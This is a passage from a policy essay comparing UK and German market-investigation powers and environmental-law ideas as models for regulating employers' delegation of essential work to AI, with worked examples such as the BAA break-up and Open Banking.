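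These figures are estimates from a computer model that draws on land use and the measures in place, according to the Chesapeake Bay Program. A model is useful because the amount of pollution that reaches the Bay in a given year depends heavily on rainfall. CBS News' *Chesapeake Bay pollution down, but water quality still short of goals* reports that nitrogen was 21.7% lower in 2023 than the year before, a bigger change than the model shows over sixteen years. But a model can also count reductions from a strip of grass that isn't absorbing much.

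### Market investigations in the United Kingdom

Most competition law punishes firms for things they did, such as fixing prices. Under the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can also investigate a market without alleging an offence, and decide whether any feature of it "prevents, restricts or distorts competition". A feature can be the structure of the market, the conduct of the firms in it or the conduct of their customers. If the CMA finds such a feature, it must take whatever action is reasonable and practicable, which can include breaking up a company, but it can't fine anyone for causing the problem.

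The best-known use concerned BAA, which owned seven British airports that handled about 60% of the country's air passengers. The government had created the company and sold it in 1987 with all three of its London airports. In March 2009 the Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, found that airports under one owner had little reason to compete for airlines. It ordered BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and either Edinburgh or Glasgow. BAA challenged the decision in court and lost, and it completed the last sale in 2013, six years after the investigation began. The CMA estimated in 2016 that the break-up would bring benefits of about £870 million by 2020. This figure deserves some caution because the CMA was judging its predecessor's work and air travel was recovering from a recession anyway.

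BAA was a single owner, so the remedy was easy to describe. An investigation of car insurance that ended in 2014 is closer to the employers example. When one driver hits another, the at-fault driver's insurer pays for the other driver's replacement car, but someone else arranges the hire and has little reason to keep the price down. Suppose ten equal insurers each add £10 million a year to the bills their rivals must pay. Each gains about as much as it loses, but the extra hire and administration costs still raise everyone's premiums. An insurer that stopped on its own would lose £10 million and still pay the extra costs its rivals added. The CMA found that this arrangement harmed competition, although no insurer could have ended it alone. But it found no remedy that was both effective and proportionate, and acted only on other problems in the market.

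The remedy most relevant to software is Open Banking. After an investigation of retail banking, a 2017 order required the nine largest banks in Great Britain and Northern Ireland to open up current-account data by January 2018, so that customers could use it with other providers. In January 2023 the CMA announced that the work was substantially complete and that six of the nine banks had implemented every requirement, according to ABC Money's *CMA removes 23 market remedies and keeps 6 after review of 33* (2026).

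The CMA's investigation of cloud computing is one of the few current uses of these powers mentioned in its *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026). The inquiry group concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of UK spending and that fewer than 1% of customers switched supplier each year. It recommended that the CMA consider using separate powers over designated digital firms, and imposed no remedies itself. So even these unusually broad powers led back to designation when two suppliers dominated the market.

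The regime nearly changed in 2026. A formal review can currently take more than three years, and in January the government proposed a single process lasting 12 to 24 months, which the CMA strongly supported. In *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime*, Linklaters welcomed the shorter timetable but asked whether it would leave enough time for remedies as large as Open Banking. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Proposals To Improve The Mergers And Markets Regimes* (2026) describes another part of the proposal, a new legal test of "adverse effect on consumers". According to Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed changes to the competition regime* (2026), this test would have let the CMA act on consumer problems even where competition was working.

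The government announced a Competition Reform Bill in May, but Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026) reported in November that the new prime minister's team appeared to have shelved it. In a market investigation, the CMA must still find harm to competition before it can impose a remedy.

### Germany's version, and the one the EU dropped

Germany adopted a similar power in November 2023, as section 32f of its competition act. After an inquiry into a sector, the Bundeskartellamt, the federal competition authority, can act if it finds a "significant and continuing" disruption of competition that its other powers probably can't cure. It can then impose remedies on firms that contribute substantially to the disruption through their conduct and their importance in the market, even if no firm has broken the law. The remedies can include access to data or common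 technical standards.

The authority can order a company to sell assets only if the company is dominant or has been designated as especially important across markets. It must also protect the owner from having to sell far below value. Suppose an auditor values a business at €1 billion. If the best offer is below €500 million, the company can keep the business. If the business sells for €700 million, the company receives half of the €300 million shortfall as compensation.

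The Bundeskartellamt opened its first case under these provisions in March 2025, on the wholesale market for petrol and diesel. Many wholesale contracts depend on prices that specialist agencies publish, which could make the market easier to influence or help suppliers keep their prices aligned without an agreement. The authority had begun its inquiry in 2022, when fuel prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, so it took about three years before it could consider remedies.

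The European Commission considered an EU-wide tool of this kind in June 2020. The broadest of its four options would have covered every sector and allowed remedies for structural problems without a finding of dominance or wrongdoing. By December the Commission had dropped the idea as a separate law and proposed the Digital Markets Act instead. Under that act, it uses market investigations mainly to designate large platforms as "gatekeepers", update their duties and deal with repeated breaches. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended reviving the broader tool.

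### Remedies for firms that did nothing wrong

One objection to these powers is that a firm can obey every rule and still lose part of its business. BAA's investors bought a company whose structure the government had chosen, and a competition authority broke it up two decades later. If officials can do this whenever they think a market could work better, investors may demand higher returns or stay away. The legal test gives investors limited guidance, because almost any feature of a market restricts competition somewhat.

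Critics also worry about who decides cases. A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda* complains of "due process contortions" when the CMA investigates and decides its own cases. The existing safeguard is a panel of about 30 independent members, some of whom run each market investigation from beginning to end. The shelved bill would have replaced them with committees of the CMA's board. The government argued that the CMA's leaders answer to Parliament for decisions they may not take part in. Mondaq's *Refining The UK Competition Regime* counters that outsiders protect against confirmation bias. It adds that courts overturn these decisions only for irrationality or an error of law or process, and the government did not propose a fuller appeal, which makes the panel a more important safeguard.

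The costs of a remedy can also outlast the problem it addresses. In 2026 the CMA reviewed 33 market remedies, 60% of those in force. ABC Money reports that the CMA decided to remove 23, partly remove two and keep six, with two still under consideration. That means the CMA judged that roughly two in five of all its market remedies had become unnecessary, and firms had still been paying to comply with them. New laws had overtaken some of the discarded remedies, and one of the 23 had governed how the BBC promoted its magazines on air. The shelved bill would have required a review every ten years and given remedies an expiry date.

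Defenders reply that these orders concern future conduct. They carry no fine for past conduct and no finding of guilt, and a firm usually has months or years to comply. This answers much of the complaint about fair notice but not the one about cost, because a firm loses money in a forced sale whether or not the sale is called a penalty. Germany's compensation rule addresses cost better, though it covers only half of the shortfall.

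A duty to run essential tasks without AI for a few days a year would burden a firm much less than a forced sale would. But the case for independent decision-makers, a fixed review date and a proper estimate of costs still applies, particularly because the regulator would impose the duty on 2,000 employers at once.

### Smuha's proposals from environmental law

Smuha, who explains why individual lawsuits tend to miss societal harm, also draws on environmental law. But her three proposals concern what the public can find out and who can object, rather than limits on a total or new powers over markets.

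She first proposes that public authorities check whether organisations using AI meet standards written to protect the interest at stake, such as the rule of law, instead of leaving enforcement to people who can afford to sue. Organisations whose systems could affect such an interest would have to publish an impact assessment in advance. For example, a public office that wanted AI to help decide benefit claims would assess the effect on democracy and the rule of law before buying the system, and anyone could comment. Independent auditors could later check how the system was working.

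The second proposal is an agency to monitor AI's effects on society, modelled on the European Environment Agency, which collects and publishes information about the state of the environment. Smuha admits that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but suggests breaking such interests into more concrete elements, as existing rule-of-law indices do.

Smuha's third proposal is a set of rights that people could use without showing personal injury. It follows the Aarhus Convention, an international agreement that lets people obtain environmental information from public authorities, take part in environmental decisions and go to court. In AI policy, anyone could ask how a public body uses an AI system, comment before it buys one, and challenge a decision that skipped the required assessment. She would also explore extending these rights to cover AI use by private companies.

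Environmental law shows where such rights can fall short. The convention lets countries require a "sufficient interest" before someone can sue, and the EU courts refused to hear the case brought by the families who challenged the EU's climate target. An impact assessment also usually obliges an authority only to consider the damage. Under a similar rule, an employer could publish an honest forecast that its staff would lose essential skills and still go ahead.

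Small steps can escape assessment altogether. Ireland once required an environmental assessment for peat extraction only on sites of 50 hectares or more. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that a threshold based on size alone was unlawful, because many smaller projects could together do serious damage without being assessed. An AI law that exempted small purchases would have the same flaw, and it would exempt every purchase in the employers example.

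### A quantity, a limit and someone to carry it out

A budget for the invented economy would need a unit. Nitrogen can be budgeted in kilograms because a kilogram does much the same damage whichever farm it comes from, and it all ends up in the same river. Decisions and skills have no such common unit, because decisions differ in importance and one skill can't replace another. A haulage firm that keeps twice as many route planners as it needs doesn't help a hospital that can no longer write its own rota. The regulator would therefore need separate budgets for different kinds of essential work, and employers could not simply trade allowances as power stations did.

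It would also need a lawful limit. States base a river's pollution limit on the use they want the river to have. A legislature could similarly decide that hospitals, banks and food suppliers must be able to run for a month without AI, then work out how many trained people that takes. A rule that people must make half of all decisions would be simpler to write, but it has no comparable purpose. GAO's experts described a Maryland mining area where the state might correct the water's acidity and still leave a damaged stream unfit for wildlife. Similarly, employers could meet a quota of human signatures even if their staff had forgotten how to do the work.

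The choice of who must comply would matter most. Suppose the law bound only the 300 banks, airlines and non-profit hospitals among the 2,000 employers, because they already have regulators. Even if those 300 delegated nothing, people would make only about 45% of the economy's decisions after ten years, because the other 1,700 would carry on as before. Like the factories on the river, the 300 would comply fully while the total got worse. A budget would have to bind all the large employers or pay those it didn't bind, and experience in the Chesapeake suggests that payment takes decades.

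A market investigation would reach everyone more easily, since the authority could look at all three vendors and their customers together and treat the employers' habits as a feature of the market. But it would have to show harm to competition, and the employers delegate because they compete so hard. The authority might order the vendors to make their systems compatible, as it did with bank data. Employers could then change vendor more cheaply, which could lower prices and make them delegate faster. The test in the shelved bill would not have helped much, because consumers may well gain from cheaper goods. A legislature that wanted to protect people's ability to take work back would have to write that aim into the test. Employers and vendors would carry out the orders, but someone would still have to design a remedy that worked, which the CMA failed to do for car insurance.

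Smuha's monitoring agency would need the least new power. It could visit 100 of the 2,000 employers, chosen at random, and ask each to perform one essential task without AI. This would estimate the share of all employers that could do it to within about ten percentage points. With 400 visits, the margin would be under five points, small enough to detect a serious decline within a few years. The inspectors would have to come unannounced, because an employer that knew the date could hire back a retired planner for the week.
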